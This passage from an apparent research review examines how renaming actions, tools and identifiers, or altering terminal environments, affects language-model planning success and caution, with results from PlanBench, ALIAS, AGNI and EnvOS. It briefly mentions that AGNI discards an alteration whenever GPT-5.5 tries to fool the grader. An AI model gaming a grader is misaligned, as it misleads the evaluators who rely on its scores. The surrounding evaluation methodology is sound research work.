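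The bigger problem is that the urn question is familiar, even though the odds in it are unknown. Economists and psychologists have written about it since 1961, and their papers and textbooks describe the answer people usually give. A model trained on this material may repeat that answer regardless of how it would act with an unfamiliar tool.

An urn also gives the model nothing to investigate, whereas an agent with an unfamiliar delete command can read the manual, try the command on a copy of the data or ask the user. A study of agents needs to measure these cautious actions. A model might always choose the known urn and still run the unfamiliar command without checking.

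Heath and Tversky's design could be adapted to test models on less familiar material. A researcher could write new questions in subjects that are more and less familiar to a model, then select questions so that its accuracy is the same in both groups. For each question, the model would choose between giving its own answer and passing the question to an equally accurate source. If it passed more questions to the source in the less familiar subjects, its accuracy could not explain the difference. The researcher would still have to check whether the model estimated its chances as equal, since it might underestimate its accuracy in those subjects.

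## Planning problems with renamed actions

Researchers can change the names in a planning problem without changing the problem itself, whereas switching a bet from football to politics changes the question. Most of these renaming experiments use Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle long used in research on automated planning. They mainly measure how often a model finds a valid plan, but a few of their results are relevant to caution.

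### Blocksworld and its disguise

In Blocksworld, blocks stand on a table or on other blocks, and a hand moves them one at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block, or unstack it from one. It can take only a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top. Suppose a blue block is on an orange one and the goal is to put the orange block on the blue one. The shortest plan has four actions: unstack blue from orange, put down blue, pick up orange, and stack orange on blue.

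*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, includes disguised versions of this puzzle. One version replaces the names with random strings of letters and digits. Another, called Mystery Blocksworld, replaces them with unrelated English words. The table shows its description of picking up a block.

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
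| **Action** | Pick up block A | Attack object A |
| **What must be true first** | A is clear, A is on the table, the hand is empty | Province A, planet A, harmony |
| **What becomes true** | The hand is holding A | Pain A |
| **What stops being true** | A is clear, A is on the table, the hand is empty | Province A, planet A, harmony |

Putting down becomes "succumb", stacking becomes "overcome" and unstacking becomes "feast". If A is on B, then "A craves B".

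A classical planner is a program that searches for a plan using a formal description of the actions. It starts from the initial facts, finds the actions those facts allow, works out what each action would change, and continues until it reaches the goal. It uses names only to tell whether two facts are the same, so calling a fact "harmony" instead of "the hand is empty" makes no difference. The disguised problem is an isomorphic variant of the original, like the monster versions of the Tower of Hanoi.

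A name like "delete" also gives a language model hints about what the action does. Opaque renaming replaces meaningful names with meaningless symbols, such as "op7" or random strings, which removes both the hints and the familiarity. The words in Mystery Blocksworld instead bring misleading associations. Renaming doesn't hide any rules, because the prompt still states every condition and effect.

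### How much renaming lowers success

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues found in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) that the early models GPT-3 and BLOOM produced valid plans only about 3% of the time, even for the ordinary puzzle. GPT-4 later solved 34.3% of the ordinary problems in PlanBench, 4.3% of the Mystery problems and 2% of those with random strings.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested it on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The model solved 97.8% with the ordinary names, 52.8% in the Mystery version and 37.3% with a new set of random strings as names. The planner Fast Downward solved all 600 in every version, in about a quarter of a second each.

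o1-preview also solved 23.6% of 110 longer problems with ordinary names, whose shortest plans had 20 to 40 steps. These results fill three cells of the familiarity and difficulty grid for one model. Making the problems longer lowered its success rate more than changing the names did.

In the same study, the researchers tested whether missing hints explain the effect of renaming by giving GPT-4 a dictionary that translated each Mystery term back into ordinary language. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems. Either the missing hints were only part of the difficulty, or GPT-4 could not make good use of the dictionary.

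Renaming matters much less for some newer models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on eight kinds of planning problem, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They replaced all the names with random strings and used a program to check the plans. The table shows how many problems each model solved.

| | Blocksworld, ordinary names (of 45) | Blocksworld, renamed (of 45) | All eight kinds, ordinary names (of 360) | All eight kinds, renamed (of 360) |
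|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 19 | 3 | 157 | 93 |
| **GPT-5** | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 35 | 39 | 233 | 203 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 34 | 31 | 245 | 231 |

Each model had one attempt at each problem, so the small differences may be due to chance.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference between models. Without a planner, Gemini-3-flash solved 97.0% of Mystery Blocksworld problems and GPT-5.4 solved 33.3%. On package-delivery problems, Gemini-3-flash did equally well with ordinary and misleading names, while GPT-5.4 fell from 49.3% to 7.3%. These scores are less reliable than those of Corrêa and colleagues because another language model graded each plan against a reference answer and could have marked a valid but different plan as wrong.

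A model that does equally well with both sets of names would be a good subject for a study of caution, for the same reason as with the invented texts in *MemoReason*. But the researcher would have to check that the renamed problem was unfamiliar to the model. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it consistently recognized four of the eight kinds of problem, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone, and never recognized the other four. Recognition doesn't seem to explain its high scores, since it solved seven fewer problems in each group after the renaming, but a model that recognizes Blocksworld may have no reason to be wary of the new names.

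### Renaming a few names at a time

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) varied the amount of renaming and counted refusals. They tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, on 40 Blocksworld problems.

They chose problems that a breadth-first search could solve within a fixed limit. This search examines every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on, so the first plan it finds is the shortest. The problems were structurally easy. The shortest plans for the 126 that the search solved had at most 10 steps, with a median of 4.

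Debnath and colleagues then replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the names of actions and facts with meaningless ones. Blocksworld has nine such names, so each level replaces about two more. They used the same replacements in the rules and in the problem, and did not change the starting position, the goal or the effects of each action. The shortest plan for each problem therefore had the same length at every level.

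A program graded each answer by simulating the plan one action at a time. It rejected the plan, with no partial credit, if a line was malformed, if an action's conditions weren't met when its turn came, or if the goal wasn't met at the end.

| Names replaced | Valid plans | 95% confidence interval | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 67.5% | 52.0% to 79.9% | 0% |
| **25%** | 62.5% | 47.0% to 75.8% | 0% |
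| **50%** | 47.5% | 32.9% to 62.5% | 0% |
| **75%** | 37.5% | 24.2% to 53.0% | 0% |
| **100%** | 40.0% | 26.3% to 55.4% | 0% |

The model solved 27 of the 40 problems with the ordinary names and 16 with all names replaced. Structural difficulty was the same in both versions, so it can't explain the drop.

The size of the drop is uncertain. The confidence intervals for the first and last levels overlap slightly, but they treat the two levels as separate samples when both contain the same 40 problems. Counting the problems the model solved at one level and missed at the other would be more informative. A net loss of 11 is stronger evidence of a drop if the model lost 11 problems and gained none than if it lost 19 and gained 8. The results at 75% and 100% differ by only one problem, which is too little to show whether success levels off.

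Another test in the same paper gave the same model two separately generated sets of 40 problems. It solved 30% with the ordinary names and 35% with all names replaced. Because the sets contained different problems, this is a weaker test of renaming, and Debnath and colleagues have no explanation for the result. Two smaller models did worse on the renamed set, one of them falling from 40% to 0%, and a third solved no problems in either set.

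### Why the model never refused

Debnath and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it was empty or consisted of the phrase NO_PLAN. None of the model's 200 answers across the five levels was a refusal. The whole drop in success with renaming came from plans with malformed actions or actions that weren't possible at that point. On this one measure, renaming did not make the model more cautious.

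If either novelty alone or the lower chance of success had made the model more inclined to decline, refusals should have risen as the names became stranger. They did not, though a small effect could have gone unnoticed, since zero refusals in 40 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

The model could roughly judge how long a plan a problem needed. In a separate test, Debnath and colleagues showed it 20 problems from other domains with the lengths of their shortest plans, then asked it to rate the difficulty of new problems from 0 to 100. The correlation between its ratings and the actual shortest lengths was 0.85 for ordinary Blocksworld and 0.72 for a renamed version, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. They did not ask the model to predict whether its own plan would be wrong, which is different from predicting that a plan will be long.

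The experiment also gave the model little opportunity to be cautious. The instructions were to find a valid plan and output only that plan, or to answer NO_PLAN if the problem was unsolvable. Every problem had a solution. A model that suspected a solution existed but doubted its own plan had no way to express that doubt, since NO_PLAN would have been a false claim about the problem. The model also couldn't try an action to see its result, or ask what a name meant. The experiment didn't record any checking the model did before answering.

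An invalid plan also scored the same as a refusal, so always guessing would maximize a model's score. Suppose instead that a valid plan earned one point, a refusal earned nothing and an invalid plan lost one point. The model would gain an average of 0.35 points per answer on the ordinary problems, where its success rate was 67.5%, and lose 0.20 on the fully renamed ones, where it was 40%. Given accurate estimates of these rates, it would score highest by answering the ordinary problems and declining the fully renamed ones. Those refusals would still be a response to difficulty, so the researcher would also need a comparison set of problems with ordinary names that the model solves only 40% of the time.

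In the o1 study, by contrast, the model gave up more often after renaming. Valmeekam and colleagues recorded how often o1-preview called a problem impossible, using 600 solvable problems and 100 that they had made unsolvable by adding a conflicting goal.

| | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| **Solvable problems it called impossible** | 0% | 11.5% |
| **Unsolvable problems it called impossible** | 27% | 16% |
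| **Unsolvable problems it answered with a full plan** | 54% | 79% |

With renamed actions, o1-preview called more of the solvable problems impossible, as the first row shows, but fewer of the unsolvable ones, and it wrote full plans for problems that had no solution. A model that had become more willing to give up should have called more of both kinds impossible. This looks more like a loss of ability to tell the two apart than a change in caution. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompt for the renamed problems included a worked example and the other prompt did not.

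Only the unsolvable problems reveal this, which is another reason to include tasks on which declining is correct, as Liu and colleagues did.

### When the new words trigger a safety filter

Renaming can also produce refusals unrelated to novelty or difficulty. Valmeekam and colleagues could not test Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on Mystery Blocksworld because, according to the record in their appendix, a safety filter stopped its output. The filter rated the probability of dangerous content as medium, and the probabilities of harassment, hate speech and sexual content as negligible. The same model solved up to 23.8% of the problems in the ordinary version.

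The likely cause is the vocabulary. In Mystery Blocksworld, the model must "attack" an object, after which the object is in "pain". Counting every missing answer as a refusal would have shown Gemini's refusal rate rising from almost zero to 100% after the renaming, even though the underlying problems were still about moving colored blocks.

Valmeekam and colleagues didn't test Gemini 1.5 Pro on the random strings, which would have helped to confirm this. The filter would have let those answers through if the words were the cause, and stopped them if the cause was something else in the prompt.

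Researchers can guard against the problem by recording why each answer ended and counting filtered answers separately from the model's own refusals. They can also try several sets of replacement words to see whether refusals depend on the set. The choice of words matters for agents too, since a tool's new name can sound dangerous or reassuring regardless of what the tool does. If a harmless search command were called "purge", an agent might ask for permission because of the word and not because the command was new.

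### Reasoning length is not a measure of caution

The length of a model's reasoning before it answers seems to be another measure of caution. Researchers count it in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Longer reasoning would count as caution if the model spent the extra time checking its plan.

The length of o1-preview's reasoning poorly reflected how much work a problem required. Valmeekam and colleagues found that, on Blocksworld problems, it did not track the number of positions a search program must examine to find a solution. On Mystery Blocksworld, the model reasoned for longer when the shortest plan was longer, but in another comparison its reasoning did not grow with the number of steps as expected. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had limited how many tokens this early version could use, which would have flattened the relationship on harder problems.

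o1-preview reasoned for longer when the names changed, averaging 40 seconds on a problem with ordinary names, 83 seconds on the Mystery version and 111 seconds with random strings. Its success rate also fell, so the extra time could be a response to novelty, difficulty or both.

The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are more suggestive because its success barely changed. Corrêa and colleagues found that the model used substantially more reasoning tokens on renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Even so, this is weak evidence of caution. Models usually split a random string into several tokens but treat a common word as one, so the count would rise even if the reasoning had the same steps. The model may also have used tokens to work out which familiar puzzle it was solving, or to look up the rule for each action again. To test for caution, a researcher would have to read the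 reasoning and count how often the model rechecked a step it had already planned.

The plans themselves may offer a better measure. Corrêa and colleagues noticed that in Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block to the table and then built the goal from scratch, even when part of a stack was already correct. This takes extra moves but leaves less room for error. Since renaming doesn't change the length of the shortest plan, a researcher could count the extra moves under each set of names. An increase after renaming might mean that the model had chosen a safer method, or only that it could no longer find a shorter plan. Asking for the shortest plan in a separate run would help distinguish these. If the model could find it under both sets of names, but chose longer plans more often under the new names when not asked for the shortest, caution would be the more likely explanation.

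## Tools and code with renamed identifiers

Researchers can rename an agent's tools just as they renamed the actions in Blocksworld. But tools usually come with written descriptions, so an agent can often learn what a tool does without relying on its name. Experiments with renamed tools and code suggest that new names make a task harder for several reasons besides unfamiliarity. These experiments measure success, and none counts how often a model checks, asks or declines, although a few results are relevant to how to measure this.

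### What an agent loses with a name

Suppose an agent knows a command called "delete_records" from training, and a researcher renames it "op7". As with the renamed planning problems, the agent loses the hint in the name, but a good description restores most of it.

Renaming "delete_records" to "op7" may also create the unfamiliarity that a study of novelty needs, by preventing the agent from using what it learned about the command in training, such as which arguments it takes and what tends to go wrong. If that knowledge is tied to the name, a description of "op7" won't necessarily help the agent recall it.

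A new name can also make a command harder to use because an agent may confuse "op7" with "op17" or miscopy a long random string. This difficulty would arise even if the agent had never seen the command under any name.

Renaming a command could lead an agent to make extra checks for different reasons. It might open the manual because it can't guess what "op7" does, try the command on a single record because it has no experience with it, or list the tools again because it is unsure of the spelling. Only the trial on a single record would clearly be a response to novelty.

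### Opaque names for database tools

*Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on questions about 11 databases, using three collections of tools. SLOT-BIRD has seven general tools, such as one for filtering rows and one for sorting them, and an agent usually has to combine several calls. SEL-BIRD divides these into narrower tools, including a separate one for reading each column. REST-BIRD has tools built for particular questions, so the agent needs only one call but has to find the right tool among about 125.

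They then replaced every function name with "func" plus a number and every argument name with "ARG" plus a number. For example, a tool for looking up the ratio of free school meals in a county lost its name but kept its description. The table shows how often agents built on four models from 2024 completed the tasks before and after the renaming.

| | Tools available per question | Calls needed per question | Completed with original names | After renaming |
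|---|---|---|---|---|
| **REST-BIRD** | 125 | 1 | 32% to 50% | Fell by 3% |
| **SEL-BIRD** | 49 | 2.9 | 5% to 17% | Nearly zero |
| **SLOT-BIRD** | 7 | 2.7 | 6% to 15% | Nearly zero |

(Elder and colleagues don't specify whether the 3% is in percentage points, but the drop is small either way.)

They attribute the difference to the tool descriptions. REST-BIRD's descriptions specify exactly what each tool looks up, while those in the other two collections are more general and harder to interpret. If this is right, renaming mainly removed information, and it removed little where the descriptions already supplied it.

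This is plausible, but the collections differ in other ways. In SLOT-BIRD and SEL-BIRD, the agents had to make nearly three calls per question, and one wrong call can spoil the answer. The agents were also close to failing before the renaming. Some tool descriptions also refer to arguments by name. For example, the description of SLOT-BIRD's sorting tool mentions "key_name", which the renaming turns into a numbered label. Unless the researchers also updated the description, the renaming would have left it referring to an argument that no longer existed.

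Live API-Bench is poorly suited to measuring caution because its tools only read data, so the agent never has to decide whether to take a permanent action. Counting calls would also be misleading, because a researcher who treated repeated reads as verification would mistake stuck agents for careful ones. With the original names, the agents got stuck repeating the same step in 32% to 60% of SLOT-BIRD runs, compared with 1% to 5% of REST-BIRD runs.

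### New names for tools a model trained on

In *EO-GYM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), renaming tools made almost no difference to a model trained to answer questions about satellite images. The model had 35 tools, including ones that retrieve older images of a place or switch from optical images to radar. Ma and colleagues trained it on about 7,600 worked examples that used the original tool names, then renamed all the tools and tested it on 1,436 new questions.

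The model's first answer was right 65% of the time with the original names and 66% with the new ones. With the original names, it made 2.51 times as many calls as the reference solutions, compared with 2.50 times as many with the new ones. About 0.3% of its calls failed under each set of names.

The number of tool calls is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring verification. A model that had become warier of its tools would probably have made more calls to confirm what it found. But the count doesn't distinguish checks from retries or ordinary steps, so more checking could go unnoticed if the model made fewer calls for other purposes. The tools also only gather evidence, so the model had little reason to be wary.

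Ma and colleagues conclude that the model learned what each tool does instead of memorizing its name. How strongly the result supports this depends on the new names, which they don't list in their discussion of the test. If a tool for fetching images still had "image" in its name, the model would have lost little information. Opaque names would be a harder test. We therefore can't attribute the contrast with Live API-Bench to the difference between synonym and opaque renaming, especially since the models, training and tasks also differed.

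### Changing names, descriptions and arguments separately

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, changed one part of a tool at a time. They gave two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-9B, about 1,000 requests, each with a short list of tools. The models had to choose the right tool and fill in its arguments.

In one request, a user asks for the exchange rate from euros to dollars on a past date. The correct tool is "currency_conversion.get_rate", which Qi and colleagues renamed "fx_historical_lookup". The new name has a related meaning but shares no words with the old one, so this is synonym renaming. In other conditions, they reworded the tool's description, renamed its arguments, or changed the name, description and arguments together. The correct tool was always available, and its description still explained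 what it did.

They report only the rate of wrong tool choices for some conditions and the total error rate for others. The table gives both rates for every condition, calculated with their formulas.

| | Llama: wrong tool | Llama: any error | Qwen: wrong tool | Qwen: any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 22.8% | 32.4% | 19.4% | 28.7% |
| **New tool name** | 50.4% | 57.4% | 47.6% | 54.5% |
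| **Reworded description** | 31.6% | 41.0% | 29.4% | 38.5% |
| **New argument names** | 26.5% | 46.2% | 20.9% | 43.4% |
| **All three** | 46.6% | 59.6% | 41.9% | 56.8% |

Renaming the tool more than doubled the rate of wrong choices, even though the new name was meaningful and the description was unchanged. Rewording the description had a much smaller effect. A researcher can't predict the effect of completely renaming a tool by adding up the effects of smaller changes. For Llama, the three changes made separately raised the rate of wrong choices by a total of 40 percentage points, but making them together raised it by only 24.

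Qi and colleagues renamed only the correct tool, which probably exaggerates the effect of the new name. In the exchange-rate example, the correct tool, now called "fx_historical_lookup", appeared beside "currency_conversion.get_latest_rate", which returns today's rate but has the more obvious name. A model may have chosen the wrong tool because its name seemed to fit the task, rather than because the correct tool's name was unfamiliar. Renaming every tool on the list, as Elder and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

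Another experiment provides better evidence that models rely on remembered names. Qi and colleagues gave six models 300 requests with the list of tools hidden, and asked each model ten times per request which tool it would use. A model that gave the same name nearly every time had a strong expectation about the tool for that request. The researchers then offered a tool that did the same job but had a different name and a reworded description.

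When the tool did not match its expectations, Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tool 18% of the time for the fifth of requests where those expectations were weakest, and 79% of the time for the fifth where they were strongest. When the tool did match, the model chose wrongly only 5% to 6% of the time in every group. So the requests with strong expectations were harder than the others only when there was a mismatch. Qi and colleagues did not change the strength of the expectations, so something else about those requests could also have contributed.

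A name can be new and still fit what a model expects. If a model expects a tool called "fetch_weather_info", then "retrieve_weather_data" is new but compatible, while "geo_obs_historical" conflicts with the expectation. Qi and colleagues chose pairs like this, in which both names differed from the expected one by about the same amount in spelling. They had trained a simple classifier to score conflict from 0 to 1 based on the model's internal activity. For Llama, the average score was 0.24 for expected names, 0.41 for compatible new names and 0.81 for conflicting ones.

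These scores don't measure success or caution, but they suggest comparing how much an agent checks when the same kind of tool has different names. An agent may check more because it expected a different tool rather than because the tool is unfamiliar. If it checks more with "geo_obs_historical" than with "retrieve_weather_data", spelling alone can't explain the difference.

Qi and colleagues also tested Relign, a method that trains models to hesitate before making a doubtful tool call. It lowered Llama's rate of wrong choices from 22.8% to 14.6% with the original tools but raised it from 50.4% to 55.2% with the new tool names. They call this pattern "hallucination escape", in which a method reduces errors on the kind of tools used to tune it but adds enough errors elsewhere to cancel the gain. They don't report how often the model hesitated.

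### How grading can exaggerate the effect of new names

*ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) has the best control for a renaming study. It tested how well models write specifications in TLA+, a language engineers use to describe how a system should behave so that a program called a model checker can look for design errors. The models had to write specifications for 111 systems from English descriptions.

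Bisharat and colleagues made a second version of every task by replacing the names of variables, constants and other parts with random names of the same length. They changed these names in the descriptions too, but kept most ordinary words such as "process". The renamed reference specifications still passed the model checker, so the two versions had the same structure.

With the benchmark's usual grading, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 28.3% of attempts at the original tasks and 18.2% of attempts at the renamed ones. Someone who assumed the two versions were equally hard would conclude that the model had memorized many of the originals.

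Most of the drop came from the grading. The checker looks for properties by name, and 78 of the 111 task descriptions omitted at least one required name. A model could sometimes guess a conventional name such as "TypeOK", but not a random replacement such as "Octvcq". On these 78 tasks, Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 11.3% to zero.

Bisharat and colleagues then graded the same answers by behavior, checking whether each specification allowed the same sequences of states as the reference, whatever names it used. The table compares the two methods on the 90 tasks that both could grade.

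| Claude Opus 4.8 | Original names | Random names | Drop in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Graded by name** | 31.8% | 21.3% | 10.4 | 4.7 to 16.9 |
| **Graded by behavior** | 38.4% | 35.3% | 3.1 | −0.9 to 7.3 |

Grading by behavior removed about 70% of the drop. The method also rejected some answers that may have been right, and counting them all as correct would make the drop 5.1 points. For GPT-5, the drop was 2.4 points with grading by name and zero with grading by behavior.

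A study of caution could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a scoring program records a check whenever an agent calls "count_rows" before a deletion. If the researcher renames that tool "op3" but forgets to update the program, the agent will seem to have stopped checking. Scoring each call by what it does avoids this problem.

### The cost of new names on unseen tasks

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly which specifications were in the training data for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5. Bisharat and colleagues therefore gave open models extra training. They split the test tasks in half, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on each half, and tested both copies on all the tasks. Every task was familiar to one copy and new to the other. They did the same with the larger model Gemma 4 31B.

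The table shows how many percentage points the models' success rates fell when the names changed, with confidence intervals in brackets. Success was graded by behavior.

| | Tasks in the extra training | Tasks not in the extra training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Coder-14B** | 8.2 | 4.9 (2.0 to 8.4) | 3.3 (−0.2 to 7.3) |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 4.9 | 1.3 (−2.0 to 4.9) | 3.6 (−0.9 to 8.2) |

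Renaming lowered Qwen's score by 8.2 points on tasks it had seen and by 4.9 points on tasks it had never seen. Qwen had no memory of the unseen tasks to lose, so renaming must also lower scores in some other way, and the full 8.2 points can't be due to lost familiarity with the task. The 3.3-point difference is a better estimate of that effect, but its confidence interval includes zero.

The 4.9-point drop is a less certain estimate of the effect of new names than it appears. TLA+ specifications are public, so Qwen's original training may have included some of the "unseen" tasks. Both copies also learned naming conventions from 292 other specifications, so random names were unfamiliar even on new tasks. And when Bisharat and colleagues trained another pair of Qwen models on the specifications without their descriptions, renaming lowered scores on unseen tasks by only 0.4 points, with an interval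 from −3.6 to 4.4. The effect depends on the model and its training, and it may be close to zero for some models.

The evidence is clearer that names help models retrieve what they have learned. Bisharat and colleagues measured how well each Qwen copy predicted the text of the reference specification. The copy that had trained on a task predicted the text better, and renaming removed about half of this advantage. Renaming also removed nearly a quarter of the advantage on unchanged parts of the text, such as keywords and operators. This suggests that familiar names help a model recall the text around them.

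Names may act as cues in ordinary code too. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) reported that removing names from code lowered models' scores even when the task was to work out what the code does when it runs. Names don't affect what the code does, so the models still had all the information they needed. They may have lost a cue to similar programs, though the new names could also have lowered scores by being harder to keep track of.

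### Controls for a study of caution

Researchers studying caution with renamed tools should give the agent full documentation under both sets of names. The descriptions should use the new names consistently and explain what each tool does, what its arguments mean and whether the agent can undo its effects. Otherwise the agent may check more because the instructions are incomplete or contradictory. Researchers should also rename every tool on the list, so that the agent doesn't choose one just because its name is more obvious.

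Testing synonyms as well as opaque names helps show whether missing information matters. If "op7" leads to more checks than "delete_records" but "erase_entries" does not, the agent may be compensating for information the original name provided. If both new names lead to more checks, missing information is a less likely explanation. Across 61 tasks in *ALIAS*, Opus 4.8 succeeded on 39.0% of attempts with random names and 37.7% with new meaningful ones. Meaningful names gave no clear advantage, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

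The new names should also match the originals in number of tokens, not just letters. The random names in *ALIAS* had as many letters as the originals, but they increased the average length of a specification from 1,457 tokens to 1,630. Longer names can matter when a model's output length is limited. Truncated answers did not explain Qwen's lower score, however, because it still lost 9.8 points on the 43 tasks where no answer reached the limit. In an agent study, longer names could leave less room for checks.

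The researcher should also rename some tools that the model never knew, such as tools invented for the study or left out of a model's extra training. Suppose renaming a well-known deletion tool raises an agent's checks per deletion from 0.5 to 1.2, while renaming an invented one raises them from 0.9 to 1.3. Renaming then adds about 0.4 checks even when the agent has no familiarity to lose, so the other 0.3 of the 0.7 increase is the estimated effect of losing familiarity with the well-known tool.

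That 0.3 could still include checks the agent makes because it fails more often without its experience of the tool. To separate these out, the researcher would also need harder jobs under the original name, matched on success rate like the harder SQL jobs in the earlier example.

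## Terminal tasks run in an original and an altered environment

Researchers can also change how an environment behaves, which renaming a tool does not do, and give the same agent the same job in both versions. The two versions form a counterfactual environment pair if they differ in one chosen respect and share the same instruction and grading. The fullest example comes from Singh and colleagues, who built an automated system called AGNI to produce their altered terminal tasks. Most of their results are about task success, but they also report some behaviour relevant to caution.

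### How AGNI alters a task

AGNI starts with a task that GPT-5.5 has completed in at least one of eight attempts. GPT-5.5 then reads the attempts and lists the assumptions that the successful ones relied on. For example, the agent might have saved its output in a folder called /workspace, assuming it could write there even though the instruction didn't guarantee this.

GPT-5.5 next proposes a change that breaks the assumption, such as making /workspace read-only. It builds the altered environment and writes a new solution that works there. The instruction stays the same, and the grader still requires the same result. An agent that tries to save its output to /workspace now gets an error, but it can restore write access and finish the job.

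AGNI keeps an alteration only if the original solution fails in the new environment and the new solution succeeds. GPT-5.5 must also succeed in at least one of eight fresh attempts, and every successful attempt must show that the model dealt with the change. If GPT-5.5 tries to fool the grader in any attempt, AGNI rejects the alteration.

A read-only folder produces an obvious error, but some alterations produce no error. In one task, the agent counts the log file lines that contain words such as ERROR. The altered environment stores the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search returns zero. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini examined the raw bytes, worked out the encoding and got the counts right. In another, GPT-5.5 treated the zeros as suspicious and repeated its searches, but still concluded that the words were absent.

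### Base, novel and disclosed variants

Singh and colleagues use three variants of each task. The base variant is the original. The novel variant has the altered environment and the original instruction. The disclosed variant also has the altered environment, but its instruction includes a short note describing the change without suggesting a fix. For the read-only folder, the agent would learn from the note that it can't write to /workspace, but not how to restore access.

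They measure an agent's success rate on each variant and calculate three quantities:

- Adaptation gap = base success rate − novel success rate
- Disclosure gain = disclosed success rate − novel success rate
- Recovery fraction = disclosure gain ÷ adaptation gap

For example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of base tasks, 60% of novel ones and 81% of disclosed ones has an adaptation gap of 30 points and a disclosure gain of 21 points. Its recovery fraction is 0.7, meaning that disclosure closes 70% of the gap.

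The table shows the average results for seven models, which attempted each task five times.

| Task set | Pairs | Base success | Novel success | Adaptation gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Endless Terminals** | 140 | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |
| **TB-Lite** | 118 | 63.6% | 37.6% | 26.0 |
| **Terminal-Bench 2** | 87 | 56.2% | 39.8% | 16.5 |

(The last gap differs from the subtraction because of rounding.)

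The adaptation gap can be misleading when models start from different success rates. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3's success rate fell by 14.3 points and GPT-5.5's by 9.1, but Mistral-Large-3 lost about two-thirds of its successes while GPT-5.5 lost about a tenth.

Success on the base tasks also doesn't reliably predict success on the novel ones. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini did better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the original environments (94.5% to 89.4%) but worse in the altered ones (61.9% to 74.2%). The same alteration can therefore be harder for one model than for another with similar base success, and this difference in difficulty may lead the models to differ in how much they check.

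### What disclosure removes

On Endless Terminals, disclosure recovered 71.7% of the adaptation gap on average, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1% across models. Disclosure doesn't cleanly separate novelty from difficulty, so the average can't be read as novelty causing about 72% of the drop and difficulty causing the rest.

An agent that isn't told what changed has to find out, which makes the task harder. A note describing the change removes both that work and the surprise. The environment may still be unfamiliar even after the agent reads the note, because it may never have worked with a read-only folder. The agent also still has to restore write access, which it didn't have to do in the original environment.

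One of the study's training experiments gives clearer evidence that experience matters. Singh and colleagues trained one copy of the small model Qwen3-8B on 8,000 ordinary tasks and another on 4,000 ordinary and 4,000 altered ones, then tested both on unseen tasks. In the original environments, the copies had similar success rates of 56.9% and 56.2%. In the altered ones, the copy trained only on ordinary tasks succeeded 11.1% of the time, while the copy trained on both kinds succeeded 27.6% of the time. Structural difficulty can't explain this difference, because both copies faced the same altered tasks.

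Comparing how often the two copies check would keep the tasks the same while varying the agent's experience with altered environments. But the copies' success rates would still differ by 16.5 points, and the training itself may have taught one copy to check more.

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested different amounts of disclosure. In its clinic task, an agent reads the location of an appointment and begins to book it. The location then changes without an announcement, and the agent has to make a booking that suits the new location. The change happens every time, but the information on the confirmation page varies. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 succeeded.

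| Information added to the confirmation page | Successful bookings |
|---|---|
| **None** | 0 of 16 |
| **A reminder to verify, with a link to the appointment record** | 2 of 16 |
| **The same reminder and link, with the current location** | 15 of 16 |

The reminder to be cautious barely improved success. But success alone doesn't show whether the agent followed the link. An agent may recheck the record and still make a bad booking, or succeed without rechecking because the page displays the new location. Kadu and colleagues therefore record visits to the original source separately from the grade.

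In their insurance task, a policy's reimbursement limit changes before the agent approves a claim. Claude Opus 5 rechecked the policy without a reminder and succeeded in all ten cases. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in one of ten, and in nine of ten when the page displayed the current policy. This gain was not statistically significant after correction for all the study's tests. The instruction referred to the policy in force at approval, and that wording may have prompted Opus 5 to recheck. A researcher comparing caution across tasks would have to rule out such differences in wording.

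Since the appointment or policy changed in every condition compared, these results show the effect of the added information, not of the change. AGNI's base variant provides the missing comparison. EnvOS also has versions where only an irrelevant record changes, and a similar control could be added to AGNI. An agent might check more just because it reads a note about something unusual. Adding a note about a harmless, irrelevant oddity to the base task would show how much extra checking the note alone causes.

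### Checking that the agent understood the change

An agent may also read the note in a disclosed variant without understanding it. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) dealt with this problem in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, which tested language models on 11 tasks with altered rules. One task was addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. A model that gives the wrong sum may have ignored the rule and added in base 10, or understood the rule and made a mistake.

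To distinguish these, they used a counterfactual comprehension check, a simpler question whose answer depends on the rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes next. The number after 18 is 20 in base 9 but 19 in base 10.

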